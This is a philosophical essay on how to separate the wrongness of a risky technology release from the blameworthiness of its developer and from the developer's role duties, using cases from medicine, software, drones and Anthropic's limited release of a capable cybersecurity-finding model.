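# Wrongness, Blame and Role Duties in Judging Risky Technology Releases

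## Wrong acts, blameworthy agents and role duties

The ethics of technology release concerns whether to make a product that may do serious harm available to everyone, to a limited group or to no one. The product may be a drug, a vehicle, a piece of software or an AI model. Critics of a release often fail to distinguish between the claims that the company ought not to have released the product, that the company or somebody in it deserves blame, and that the company fell short of what its role as developer required. Moral philosophers treat these as separate questions about an act, an agent and a role, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

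People tend to ask all these questions at once, and late. Deborah Johnson observes in her encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* that attempts to trace who had which duties, and who is to blame, mostly begin after a technology has failed, as they did after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Bhopal disaster. By then there are victims, and the questions are hard to keep apart. They are easier to separate in a small case.

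### A doctor and a dose calculator

A doctor gives a patient the standard antibiotic for an infection. The patient's records list no allergy, and no existing test would have revealed one, but the patient is allergic and dies within an hour.

The doctor's act caused the death, but she did everything required of a doctor, and hardly anyone would think she deserves blame. Philosophers disagree about whether it was wrong to give the drug. On the objective view, what one ought to do depends on the actual facts, known or not, so she ought to have given something else. On the prospective view, it depends on the evidence available when one acts, so she did what she should have done. The two sides can agree that she is blameless while disagreeing about whether she acted wrongly, so "she acted wrongly" and "she is to blame" cannot mean the same thing.

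A firm that releases a technology can be in the same position as the doctor. Suppose a firm sells a program that hospitals use to convert drug doses. Its engineers test the program on every type of machine in use, an outside reviewer checks the arithmetic, and four hospitals try it for three months. The firm then releases it everywhere. One batch of processors has a defect that nobody, including the manufacturer, could have detected. The defect causes the program to return a dose ten times too high, and a patient dies.

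Suppose instead that the engineers skipped the last round of tests to be ready for a trade fair, and that the tests would have found nothing because the defect shows only after a year of wear. The danger to patients is the same as before, but the firm has neglected a duty of its role, and somebody there may deserve blame for carelessness, even though the carelessness made no difference to the death. Or suppose that the engineers skipped the tests, but the processors were sound and nobody was hurt. The firm still neglected its duty. Neglect of a developer's role duties and harm from its product can therefore each occur without the other.

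### Wrongness and blameworthiness

An act is wrong if, all things considered, the agent ought not to have done it. There are reasons against nearly every release, but they don't always make it wrong. For example, a new medical device will injure a few of its users, which counts against selling it, but selling it isn't necessarily wrong, because the people it helps count too.

An agent is blameworthy for an act if it is fitting to blame that person or organization for it. Brink and Nelkin (2024) define the blameworthy as those who are worthy of blame, and they point out that it can still be a mistake to blame them. Blaming may do more harm than good, or the person blaming may be guilty of the same thing. A software company that shipped an untested product last year is in a poor position to denounce a rival for shipping one this year, though that may not make the rival any less blameworthy.

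Judging that someone is blameworthy may also differ from blaming them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on blame discusses Michael Zimmerman's proposal that to blame someone is to judge that there is a debit in that person's moral ledger. It raises the worry that accounts of this kind conflate blaming someone with judging them blameworthy. A regulator might conclude, without resentment or any wish to reproach anyone, that a developer is blameworthy for a release. Philosophers disagree about whether the regulator has then blamed the developer, but the finding of blameworthiness does not depend on the answer.

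### When a developer answers "we had to"

People who have to answer for a harmful release usually offer a justification or an excuse. A justification is a reason that makes an otherwise objectionable act permissible. An excuse is a fact that removes or reduces blame for a wrong act.

Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, describes justification and excuse as the only two ways in which a rational agent can explain herself as a rational agent. To justify an act is to explain it directly, by showing that there were good reasons for it and that no stronger reasons defeated them. To excuse an act is to explain it indirectly. The agent concedes that her reasons for the act were not good enough, but claims good reasons for the fear, anger or confusion out of which she acted. Erin Kelly, in *What Is an Excuse?* (2018), instead grounds excuses in considerations of fairness that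 limit how far blame is an appropriate response to wrongdoing. On both accounts, a person who offers an excuse is no longer defending the act.

The phrase "we had to" can be a justification or an excuse. For example, a firm might say it after sending out a browser update that it knew would crash some users' computers.

In one version, criminals are already using a security flaw in the old browser to empty bank accounts, the update fixes the flaw, and no less disruptive fix is ready. If the thefts are worse than the crashes, "we had to" is a justification. In another version, the update contains a feature that lets a ministry read journalists' mail, and an official has threatened to jail two of the firm's employees unless the firm releases it. Here "we had to" is better understood as an excuse. Helping the ministry spy on journalists was wrong, but fear for the two employees makes it unfair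 to blame the firm, or at least to blame it much.

Which version is true affects what others may do and what the firm owes afterwards. If the release was justified, another firm in the same position may do the same, and an engineer who sabotaged the update would have made things worse. If the release was merely excused, it sets no precedent, and an engineer who quietly disabled the spying feature would have acted admirably. In the ministry's case, most of the blame belongs to the official who made the threat, but the firm should still tell the journalists, withdraw the feature as soon as it safely can, and acknowledge that it wronged them. In the criminals' case, the firm did nothing wrong, though it may owe its users some help with their crashed computers.

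The two answers also call for different evidence. Checking the justification requires facts about the thefts, the crashes and the other possible fixes, while checking the excuse requires knowing what pressure the decision-makers were under. An excuse may also succeed in part. Brink and Nelkin describe blame and excuse as inversely related, so a weaker threat would leave the firm with more of the blame. A defence that fails to show the release was permissible may still reduce the developer's blame, but the developer must then stop calling the release right.

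Sometimes "we had to" is neither a justification nor an excuse. It may mean only that a delay would have cost money, which is a reason for releasing but usually not a strong enough one. (The reply that a rival was about to release something similar is harder to classify and needs separate treatment.) A company can also escape blame without a justification or an excuse. If a thief copies the files of an AI model and posts them online, the company did not release the model, just as someone who is pushed into a bystander did not decide to knock the bystander over. Gardner, who uses this kind of shove as his example, adds that if the person could have done something while falling to spare the bystander, one may ask why he didn't. Similarly, one may ask the company why it did not lock up its files.

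### Four combinations

Since wrongness belongs to acts and blameworthiness to agents, four combinations are possible in principle. The release decisions in the table are invented.

| Combination | Release decision | Why it belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and blameworthy | A firm's own tests show that its software makes some home batteries catch fire. A fix would take a week. The firm releases the software at once and tells nobody. | The danger far outweighs a week's sales, and the directors knew about it and were under no threat. |
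| Wrong but blameless | A small firm releases a crude face-recognition system to the police because a minister has credibly threatened to imprison its staff. | The system will put innocent people in jail, so the firm ought not to release it, but duress excuses those who gave in. |
| Permissible but blameworthy | All the evidence shows that a translation program is safe, and it is. The director ignores the evidence, convinces herself that the program will mislead refugees, and releases it because she hopes it will. | Releasing a safe and useful program is permissible. The director meant it to do harm. |
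| Neither wrong nor blameworthy | A firm tests an app that identifies crop diseases, publishes its error rates, and releases it to farmers who previously had to guess. | The benefits are large, the risks are small, and the firm took care over both. |

The doctor belongs in the second row of this table on the objective view and in the fourth on the prospective view. The minister's victims are a clearer example of blameless wrongdoing because both the facts and the evidence counted against releasing the system.

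Philosophers are most likely to challenge the third row, in which someone is to blame for doing something permissible. Johnson gives three conditions under which people typically count as blameworthy: they were able to understand and control what they did, they did something they were not supposed to do, and what they did caused some harm. The director of the translation company meets only the first. Someone who treats Johnson's conditions as strict requirements would say that the director is a nasty person who has done nothing blameworthy on this occasion. Under those conditions, however, a developer who knowingly releases something dangerous but happens to hurt nobody would also be blameless, which is harder to accept. People who think that blame depends on quality of will, meaning how much concern for others an act expresses, have no difficulty with the third row. Since this disagreement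 is real, the row should not be ruled out by definition.

Role duties, which people have because of the positions they hold, raise a further question about each row. The makers of the crop app might have forgotten to file a safety report that their industry requires. Whether that would make the release itself wrong, or only the paperwork faulty and the release still permissible, depends on what one thinks role duties are for.

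### Hart's drunken captain

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "responsible". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in a 1967 essay with a short story about a ship's captain, which Johnson reproduces in full. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone on board. He got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship and everyone else aboard. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts held him criminally responsible for his negligence and civilly responsible for the loss of life and property, and Hart's narrator adds that he is morally responsible for many deaths. Readers follow the story easily even though the word keeps changing its meaning, and Hart used it to distinguish four senses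 of "responsible".

**Role responsibility** consists of the duties that come with a position. The captain had it before the ship left port, and would have had it even on a perfect voyage. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, argues that such responsibilities often extend to results, so a captain has to get the ship and those aboard safely to their destination, not just try to. If a doctor's role were like that, the careful doctor with the allergic patient would have failed to fulfill one of her responsibilities through no fault of her own. Whether a software developer is responsible for results or only for taking care depends on what the role requires.

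**Causal responsibility** means having brought something about. The storms can be responsible in this sense just as the captain can, though nobody blames a storm. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), who adapt Hart's scheme to AI systems in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, use a deliberately broad test. Something is a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test, the faulty processor, the dose calculator and the nurse who gave the injection all caused the patient's death. Porter and colleagues warn against moving from cause to blame, because blame often falls on whoever was nearest to the accident, such as the human operator of a largely automated system.

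**Liability responsibility** is about who has to bear the consequences afterwards: punishment, compensation and, in the moral case, blame. These can fall on different people. Johnson explains that under strict liability, a company may have to pay for the harm done by a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase. Most people think he should make some recompense but is not to blame. The maker of the dose calculator may likewise owe the patient's family a large sum, and paying it would not be an admission that the release was wrong.

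**Capacity responsibility** is the ability to understand what is required of one, reason about it, and control one's conduct accordingly. The doctors found that the captain had it. Hart regarded it as a psychological condition. Gardner thinks Hart understated its importance, and that the ability to answer for oneself matters morally even when no one is considering blame or punishment. For technology releases, the practical question is who has this ability. Porter and colleagues deny that AI systems can have moral duties or be morally responsible. They accept that institutions can, but only in the weaker sense that a company's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its members. On this account, "the company is to blame" must be understood as a claim about people who work there. Many writers on business ethics grant companies more moral agency than this.

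*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses a laboratory example to separate causal, moral and role responsibility. A scientist drops a glass tube of poison because a fly gets in her eye, and colleagues die. She is causally responsible for the deaths. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible. In either case, her role gave her a duty to check her tubes for cracks. According to the same chapter, role responsibility always comes with moral responsibility, whereas Porter and colleagues say that having a role does not entail being accountable for what goes wrong. The two claims are closer than they look, because someone with a duty is open to blame if she neglects it, but has nothing to be blamed for if she does not.

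### What "irresponsible" can condemn

Two remarks in Hart's story do not fit neatly under any of his four headings: that the captain behaved irresponsibly throughout the voyage, and that incidents in his career showed he was not a responsible person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a separate use of the word, in which responsibility is a virtue, and reports that philosophers have given it less attention than any other use. On its account, an irresponsible person has duties and may be held to account like anyone else, but does not take those duties seriously. People also describe companies as irresponsible in this sense.

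A critic who calls a release irresponsible may mean that it put people in too much danger, that the people behind it were careless or callous, or that they performed their role badly, for example by cutting short a review. Imagine that a company spends a year studying the dangers of a voice-cloning program, consults fraud investigators, publishes what it has learned, and then releases the program after misjudging how much fraud is acceptable. One observer calls this irresponsible because thousands of pensioners will lose their savings. Another disagrees, because the people at the company agonised over the decision and simply got it wrong. Both observers have the same facts. They may even agree that the release was wrong and that the company took its duties seriously, in which case they disagree only about how to use the word "irresponsible".

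Defining the word more carefully will not settle every dispute over it, because the observers might disagree about what a developer owes to people who never use its product. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people who disagree about someone's duties will also disagree about whether to blame that person.

Those substantive disagreements divide the main views. On the first, a release is right or wrong depending on the risk it imposes on other people, whether or not harm occurs. On the second, blame depends on what the developer knew, controlled and cared about. On the third, the developer should be judged by the duties of its role. Some philosophers would not use the word "irresponsible" until they knew the full context, including the alternatives, benefits and safeguards. Others think that a critic may reach a presumptive verdict on the facts known so far, and that the developer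 can then overturn it with a good answer.

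## The view that a release is judged by the risk it imposes

People endangered by a release have a complaint about the release itself, whatever the developer felt or believed. Suppose a fireworks company moves its warehouse next to a school. The parents object, and the directors reply that they are fond of children and sincerely think the building is safe. This doesn't answer the parents, who want to know how likely an explosion is, how many children it would injure, and whether the company could have put the warehouse somewhere else. If the danger is bad enough, the company ought not to have moved there, and the parents can say so even if the warehouse never explodes.

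The parents object to risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm. There are practical reasons to judge the act before asking about anyone's state of mind. A board deciding whether to release a product, or a hospital deciding whether to buy it, wants to know what to do, and assigning blame doesn't yet help with that. Also, an excuse only makes sense for an act that was wrong, so nobody can tell whether the firm needs one without first deciding whether it did wrong.

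Starting with the developer's attitudes also gives odd results. It would rank a callous firm's release of a safe product below a kindly firm's release of a product that poisons a river. That may be the right way to rank the directors, but people who live by the river have good reason to rank the releases in the opposite order.

### What the release is measured against

A release can be dangerous without being wrong, because the firm's other options may be worse. The simplest account of wrongness that Michael Zimmerman considers in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) is that an act is wrong if and only if the agent has a better option. A software firm's other options might include a smaller release, a delay, a different safeguard or no release at all. Zimmerman leaves open what makes one option better than another. A consequentialist can rank the options by how much good they do, while someone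 who cares most about rights can rank them by how well they respect the rights of the people affected.

It still matters whether "better" means better in fact (the objective view) or better on the evidence (the prospective view). On a third, subjective view, a person ought to do what she believes is best. Zimmerman illustrates the difference with a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best for John, Jill believes drug B would be, and the evidence available to her favours drug C. The objective view implies that she ought to give him A, the subjective view B, and the prospective view C.

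Saying that all three answers are correct, each in its own sense of "ought", does not settle what to do. Zimmerman imagines Jill asking for advice and being told this. She would still want to know which drug to give John. A product team that got such an answer from its ethics adviser would still not know whether to release its product.

The subjective view is the hardest of the three to accept for a release. If a chief executive believes an untested car is safe only because he has a good feeling about it, the view implies that he ought to sell it, and that the pedestrians it hits cannot correctly say he did wrong. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, says this comes close to denying that moral judgement can be mistaken. The view would also leave the parents at the school with no grounds for complaint. The serious dispute is over whether to judge a release by the facts or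 by the evidence.

### Three drugs and two safeguards

The best-known argument for going by the evidence comes from a case Frank Jackson published in 1991, using a structure Donald Regan had introduced. Holly Smith's *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011) sets out Zimmerman's version with his figures. Jill again has three drugs for John's skin. She knows that drug B would cure him partially and that giving him nothing would leave him permanently incurable. She also knows that one of the other two drugs would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she has no evidence about which is which. A complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40, no treatment 0 and death −100.

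To find what Zimmerman calls the expectable value of a drug, Jill multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability on her evidence and adds the results. For A this gives 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25, and C comes out the same. B scores 40. (Expectable value differs from ordinary expected value in also allowing for uncertainty about how good the outcomes are, which does not arise here.)

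Jill should clearly give B. But B is the only drug she knows is not the best, so on the objective view she knows that giving it is wrong. Zimmerman holds that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall. Since a conscientious doctor would give B knowing that it is not the best, he concludes that giving B is not wrong and that the objective view is false. The case also refutes the idea that one should do whatever is most likely to be best, because A and C each have an even chance of being best and B has no chance.

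A technology company could be in Jill's position. It has built a program that finds security flaws in other people's software, and it has two safeguards meant to keep criminals from using the program. Exactly one safeguard works, each is equally likely to be the one that does, and running both makes the program useless. Releasing the program to everyone is worth +100 with the working safeguard and −1,000 with the other. The company could instead give the program only to some banks and hospitals it has vetted, which is worth +60, or hold it back, which is worth 0.

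| Option | If safeguard 1 works | If safeguard 2 works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone with safeguard 1 | +100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| Release to everyone with safeguard 2 | −1,000 | +100 | −450 |
| Limited release | +60 | +60 | +60 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Picking a safeguard has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450, which is much worse than not releasing the program. The limited release is the reasonable choice, but it is wrong on the objective view because a general release with the working safeguard would have been better by 40, and the board knows this when it votes. If the board instead tossed a coin and picked the working safeguard, it would have done what it ought to do on the objective view, despite a 50% chance of disaster. Anyone who finds that implausible has a reason to prefer the prospective view, apart from the general puzzle of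 moral luck.

The same figures show how confident the company would have to be in a safeguard before a general release made sense. If *p* is the probability that a particular safeguard works, releasing to everyone with that safeguard has an expected value of 100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*). This exceeds 60 only when *p* is above about 96 per cent. At 90 per cent it is −10, so the company would still do better to hold the program back. A test that revealed which safeguard works would raise the expected value from 60 to 100, so the company would have a duty to run it if the test and the resulting delay reduced that value by less than 40.

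### Graham's defence of the objective view

In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021), Peter Graham gives a qualified defence of the objective view. He begins with a case that seems to count against it. Gomez is looking for her wallet, and Chen can help by turning on the light. Chen has no reason to suspect that the switch will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. Many people think she does nothing wrong if she flips it. Graham says she acts wrongly but blamelessly, like a man who takes a stranger's coat because he mistakes it for his own identical one. He even accepts that Chen would be to blame for refusing to flip the switch, since as far as she can tell, refusing would only leave Gomez in the dark.

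Critics also complain that the objective view is useless to anyone who lacks the facts. Graham responds by comparing it to hedonism, which holds that how well someone's life goes depends on their pleasures and pains, not on their evidence. A selfish hedonist who is uncertain can still use hedonism by applying a sensible decision theory to the possible pleasures and pains. Graham suggests that a conscientious person can do the same with an objective theory of right and wrong.

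He can handle the three drugs because, according to the blog post *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), he holds that a conscientious person will choose a safe option that is slightly wrong to avoid the risk of doing something gravely wrong. The company with two safeguards can reason the same way. Picking a safeguard at random has an even chance of falling 1,100 short of the best option, so its expected shortfall is 550. The limited release is certain to fall short, but only by 40, so the company can accept that small wrong to avoid the risk of a much graver one.

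But this makes the disagreement with Zimmerman look smaller. If wrongs count in proportion to their shortfall, the option with the smallest expected shortfall always has the highest expected value, since an option's expected shortfall and expected value always add up to the same total (here 100). The defender of the objective view will then give the company the same advice as everyone else, while also saying that following it is wrong. His advice could differ if he gave grave wrongs extra weight. He might then tell a company that is 97 per cent sure of its safeguard to keep to the limited release, even though releasing to everyone has the higher expected value. That is a real difference, but it needs its own defence, and it has more to do with caution than with whether the facts or the evidence determine what is wrong.

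In *Living with Uncertainty*, a critical notice of Zimmerman's book, Clayton Littlejohn suggests another reply for the objectivist. Perhaps "I ought to give drug B" means that I ought to give B given that I don't know which of the other drugs is the cure, which would make it a conditional obligation. Littlejohn compares a teacher who thinks a student should go to law school but, knowing she won't, can conscientiously advise her to choose a good philosophy programme instead. Similarly, the company's board might say that it ought to release with the working safeguard but, since it cannot tell which one that is, ought to limit the release. Littlejohn admits that the objectivist would still have to explain what conditional obligations are.

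The objectivist's best evidence comes from advice. Suppose an outside researcher knows that safeguard 2 works and tells the board, "You ought to release with safeguard 2." She seems to be contradicting the board, which has just concluded that it ought to limit the release. As Littlejohn points out, that is hard to explain if they mean different things by "ought". But *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* contains the good reply that people with only slightly better information talk in the same way. A researcher who has run one more test and is 99 per cent sure of safeguard 2 will also say that the board ought to use it, though she does not know all the facts either. Such advice shows that people want decisions to rest on the best evidence anyone can offer, not that unknown facts settle what the board should have done before she arrived.

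### When the evidence is too hard to use

Smith thinks that Zimmerman's argument from conscience fails, and she first objects to where he draws the line. He says that a conscientious person never does what she believes to be wrong, but he allows that she may do what is very probably wrong. Suppose Jill's reading in philosophy has left her 99.98 per cent confident in the objective view. She should still give drug B, although she is almost certain that doing so is wrong, and the same is true if her confidence rises to 99.998 per cent. It is hard to see why moving from near certainty to certainty should change what she ought to do.

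Smith's second objection turns Zimmerman's argument against his own view. Harry is a doctor whose patient has a tremor. If he does nothing, the worst possible result is that the tremor continues and the patient loses the use of her right foot, which Smith values at −30. The worst result of one treatment is that she loses the use of her left hand (−110), and of another, that she loses the use of her right hand (−160). Harry has no idea of the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague tells him only that doing nothing would not maximize expectable value. Smith thinks that a conscientious Harry would still do nothing, because he would not risk the patient's hands. But then he deliberately does what he knows to be wrong on the prospective view. By his own reasoning, Zimmerman should give up that view and accept one on which people ought to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least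 bad. Smith calls this a wild conclusion and faults the argument that leads to it.

A company planning a release might have enough data to work out which of its safeguards is effective, but the analysis might be so difficult that its statisticians could easily get it wrong. On a strict reading of the prospective view, the company ought to use whichever safeguard the evidence favours. A sensible company that doubted its analysis would still choose a limited release instead. Littlejohn makes much the same point with a doctor who must solve a probability puzzle to find out which drug is the cure, and who would be crazy to risk the patient's life on his own arithmetic.

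Zimmerman later accepted that Harry should do nothing. His revised view counts only the evidence a person has taken in. This handles Harry's case, but it would let a firm reduce its obligations by not reading its own test reports. For release decisions, it seems better to count the evidence the company could get and understand with reasonable effort, and to treat the chance of misreading it as one more risk.

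Smith's objections weaken an argument for the prospective view but don't show that the view is false. They also leave open the possibility that Jill has one obligation relative to the facts and another relative to her evidence. Everyone in this dispute would give Jill the same practical advice, and that agreement is what matters for a release. The prospective view is more useful for judging what a company should have done when it had to choose, though the objective view still helps in saying what the company should try to find out.

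### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic faced a decision of this kind. It had built Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that was strikingly good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic said it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities, and that a limited set of partners would use it for defensive cybersecurity instead. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that a general release would have given attackers undisclosed flaws in every major operating system and browser.

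This clearly resembles the limited release in the table, because defenders get some of the benefit early and the company avoids betting on safeguards that may fail. The programmer Simon Willison thought the security risks credible and called the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. He also quoted Anthropic's plan to launch new safeguards with a less dangerous model, so that it could improve them before offering anything as capable as Mythos to the public. The invented company doesn't have this option. Having it makes a limited release more attractive, because a company can use the time to raise *p*.

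Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, on 9 June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it came with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities, and Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguard sufficient. On the prospective view, both that judgement and the release could have been right, provided that Anthropic's evidence about its safeguards had improved enough. With the invented figures, a company that started at even odds would have to become more than 96 per cent sure of its safeguards.

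Nobody outside the company can put real figures on these options, and the invented ones understate the risk of the limited release, since a partner could misuse or leak the model. Even after the general release, Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that making such capable models generally available comes with risks. On the objective view, whether the April restriction was wrong depends on how that month's safeguards would have performed in public, which probably nobody will ever know. Similarly, OpenAI at first withheld an earlier language model, GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless, but thezvi still thinks the worry was highly reasonable at the time.

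### Ten million people and ten deaths

A total of +60 doesn't show who gains and who loses. It might consist of +100 for a company's customers and −40 for people who have never heard of the company. Theories of permissible risk imposition differ mainly over how much it matters how gains and losses are distributed.

Suppose a firm wants to launch a drone delivery service. Ten million people live under the routes, and each faces a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by a falling drone. The expected number of deaths is therefore ten. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about one in 22,000. In the first version, all ten million are customers. In the second, they are bystanders who gain nothing, because the drones fly over them to customers in another region.

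The simplest theory is that the firm may impose the risk if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms and no available option does better. Suppose that preventing a death is worth $10 million. Ten deaths then count as $100 million, or $10 for each person under the routes. If the service is worth $30 to each of ten million customers, its benefits come to $300 million, and the launch looks permissible. But if fitting parachutes would halve the deaths at a cost of $1 per customer, it would be wrong to launch without them, because that option does better. The calculation is the same in the second version. The bystanders run the same risk, the customers elsewhere get the same $300 million, and the theory gives no weight to whether the bystanders and the customers are different people.

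Contractualists think this is a mistake. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Applying this test means comparing the objections of individual people, without adding up small benefits to many people. But does someone under the drones object that she will die, or that she has a one-in-a-million chance of dying?

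In that book, Scanlon did not discount people's objections by the probability that they would be harmed. This approach judges principles by their outcome, so the launch is hard to justify even when everyone is a customer. Somebody will almost certainly die, and her loss is far greater than that of a customer who has to collect his own parcels. The other 9,999,999 customers do not strengthen his case for the launch.

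Johann Frick, in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), argues for judging a risk from the position people are in before the outcome. On the figures above, each customer under the drones gets a service worth $30 in return for a risk that costs her $10. On this view, none of them has a reasonable objection, even though about ten of them will predictably die. Frick supports this with the example of a vaccine that gives every child in a large group the best prospects, although it will almost certainly fail a few of them. It would be strange to give all the children a worse vaccine for the sake of a child nobody can identify, whose own parents would have chosen the better one.

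Frick does not think that good odds at the start excuse everything that follows. A lottery to choose subjects for a deadly medical experiment might improve everyone's life expectancy, but the person selected can still object when the doctors arrive. Similarly, if the drone firm sees that a machine is about to fall on a particular house, it cannot tell the people inside that they accepted the odds last year.

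When the drone launch also endangers bystanders, Frick's approach supports it less easily, because the launch is no longer in the interest of everyone it endangers. It may still be permissible, since stopping it would deprive each customer elsewhere of $30 in benefit and spare each bystander a risk worth only $10. But if the service were worth $2 to each customer, the bystanders would have the stronger objection, no matter how many customers there were. In that case the theories conflict, because somebody who judged by expected benefit would allow the launch if there were a hundred million customers, whose benefits would total $200 million, twice the cost of the expected deaths.

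In another variation of the case, which matters for AI, the danger comes from a single fault with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all ten million people at once. The expected number of deaths is still ten and each person's chance of dying is unchanged, so neither a simple calculation of expected benefit nor Frick's comparison of individual prospects distinguishes this case from the drones. Many people would still consider it much worse, perhaps because a society can recover from ten deaths. Both theories would need an addition to support that judgment.

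### Rights, consent and traffic

Other philosophers start with rights. Kiesewetter discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's case of Billy, who flips the switch in his hallway as he does every evening and, through an unforeseeable series of coincidences, causes an electrical discharge that burns his neighbour Alice. Thomson thinks Billy was still obligated not to flip the switch. Scanlon disagrees. If Thomson is right, the ten people killed by drones had their rights infringed, however carefully the odds were estimated.

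Zimmerman instead thinks that people have rights against others putting them at risk, and that harming them does not in itself violate any right. Littlejohn objects that this puts the agent's perspective ahead of the victim's. Zimmerman's view seems to imply that someone who causes harm owes no compensation unless the act was risky from her own point of view, so Billy would owe Alice nothing. The view better explains why the parents can object to the fireworks warehouse before it explodes. But if every risk violated a right, all ten million people under the drones would have a grievance, and so would everyone who lives near a gas pipe. A right against risk therefore has to be limited, for example to large risks or unjustified ones.

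John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), explains what such a right might protect. Someone who sets traps in a field leaves the people who cross it with fewer safe paths, and so with less freedom to shape their own lives, even if they never step on a trap. A one-in-a-million risk from each drone flight overhead takes very little of that freedom from a customer, who can move the delivery point or cancel her subscription. Bystanders can do little about the risk short of moving house, which is a reason to take their objection more seriously than hers at the same level of danger.

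Consent widens the gap between the two versions. A customer who knows the odds and signs up anyway has a much weaker complaint, though less so if the odds were buried in the terms of service. The bystanders have not consented, and the firm could hardly ask all ten million of them. If everyone's consent were strictly required, a single refusal from someone under the route would be enough to ground every drone.

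It would also ban driving, since every trip puts pedestrians at risk and no driver asks them first. A theory that forbids all ordinary driving is probably false. Scanlon's original approach has a similar problem, because a large country's traffic will almost certainly kill someone, and the victim loses more than any driver would lose by taking the train.

Sven Ove Hansson answers this problem in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) by starting from a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because most people endangered by traffic also benefit from transport, and because speed limits, licences and compulsory insurance restrain what drivers may do to one another. In the first version, the drone service passes if it treats its customers fairly.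 In the second, a favourable total is not enough, and the service fails unless the bystanders benefit from a wider arrangement, such as one in which their own region's deliveries pass over the customers' heads.

The comparison with driving therefore helps developers less than they sometimes suppose. It shows that one may put people at some risk without asking each of them, but not that a new product is acceptable because it kills fewer people than cars do. Drunk driving is wrong even though a drunk driver usually gets home without hitting anyone. A developer whose product endangers everyone alive can appeal to hardly any system of shared benefits and restraints, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects to private companies being in a position to impose such dangers at all.

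### No agreed limit for frontier AI

Industries with a longer history of accidents have set numerical limits on acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation limit, under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing may have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In aviation the regulator sets the limit and companies have to meet it, so the companies that profit from the risk do not decide how much is acceptable. This does not guarantee a fair system of the kind Hansson has in mind.

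Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, has no agreed criteria of this sort. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. For example, a model might reach a threshold when it can help a novice attack a power station. This identifies what could go wrong but not how likely it is, which also depends on who is trying and how well the power station is protected. Without a probability and a severity, nobody can calculate the risk from a language model as the drone example did with ten million people and ten deaths. Some developers also treat a threshold as a signal to stop, while others treat it as a signal to add security measures and continue.

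They also disagree about what to measure a release against. Many developers estimate marginal risk, the amount of risk that a model adds to some baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's. The last two can mislead. If each of ten successive models is only 5 per cent riskier than the one before, each increase looks small, but the tenth leaves the risk about 63 per cent higher than at the start. On the views set out above, a release should be compared with the other things the company could do now, which do not include a rival's product.

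Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, particularly when some of the harms are hard to quantify. They also report that developers' frameworks rarely explain how to combine separate risks into a judgement about the whole model, or whether one unacceptable risk is enough to rule it out. A critic can still argue that a company passed over a safer option, as a board would if it gambled on one of the two safeguards, because that argument only requires comparing the options. If the company chose the safest way of releasing a model, it is much harder to show that the remaining risk was still too high.

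## The view that blame depends on what the developer knew, controlled and cared about

Comparing a release with the company's other options can show that the release was wrong, but not who is to blame for it. Suppose two firms sell gas heaters with the same faulty valve. At one firm, an engineer checked the valve with a gauge that gave false readings, and she had no reason to suspect it. At the other, the director read a report on the fault and did nothing because a recall would have cost him his bonus. Both firms' customers are in the same danger, but if they learned how it came about, they would rightly resent the director and not the engineer. A new gauge would keep the engineer from repeating her mistake, but it wouldn't change the director's conduct, because he already knew about the fault and put his bonus first.

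P. F. Strawson built a theory of responsibility on reactions like these. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), he wrote that if someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will feel a resentment at the contempt that you don't feel at the accident. Resentment, on this view, is a response to ill will or indifference in people's actions. This explains why people can excuse themselves by saying "I didn't know" or "I was pushed." The injury is just as bad, but they are denying that it came from a lack of regard for the victim.

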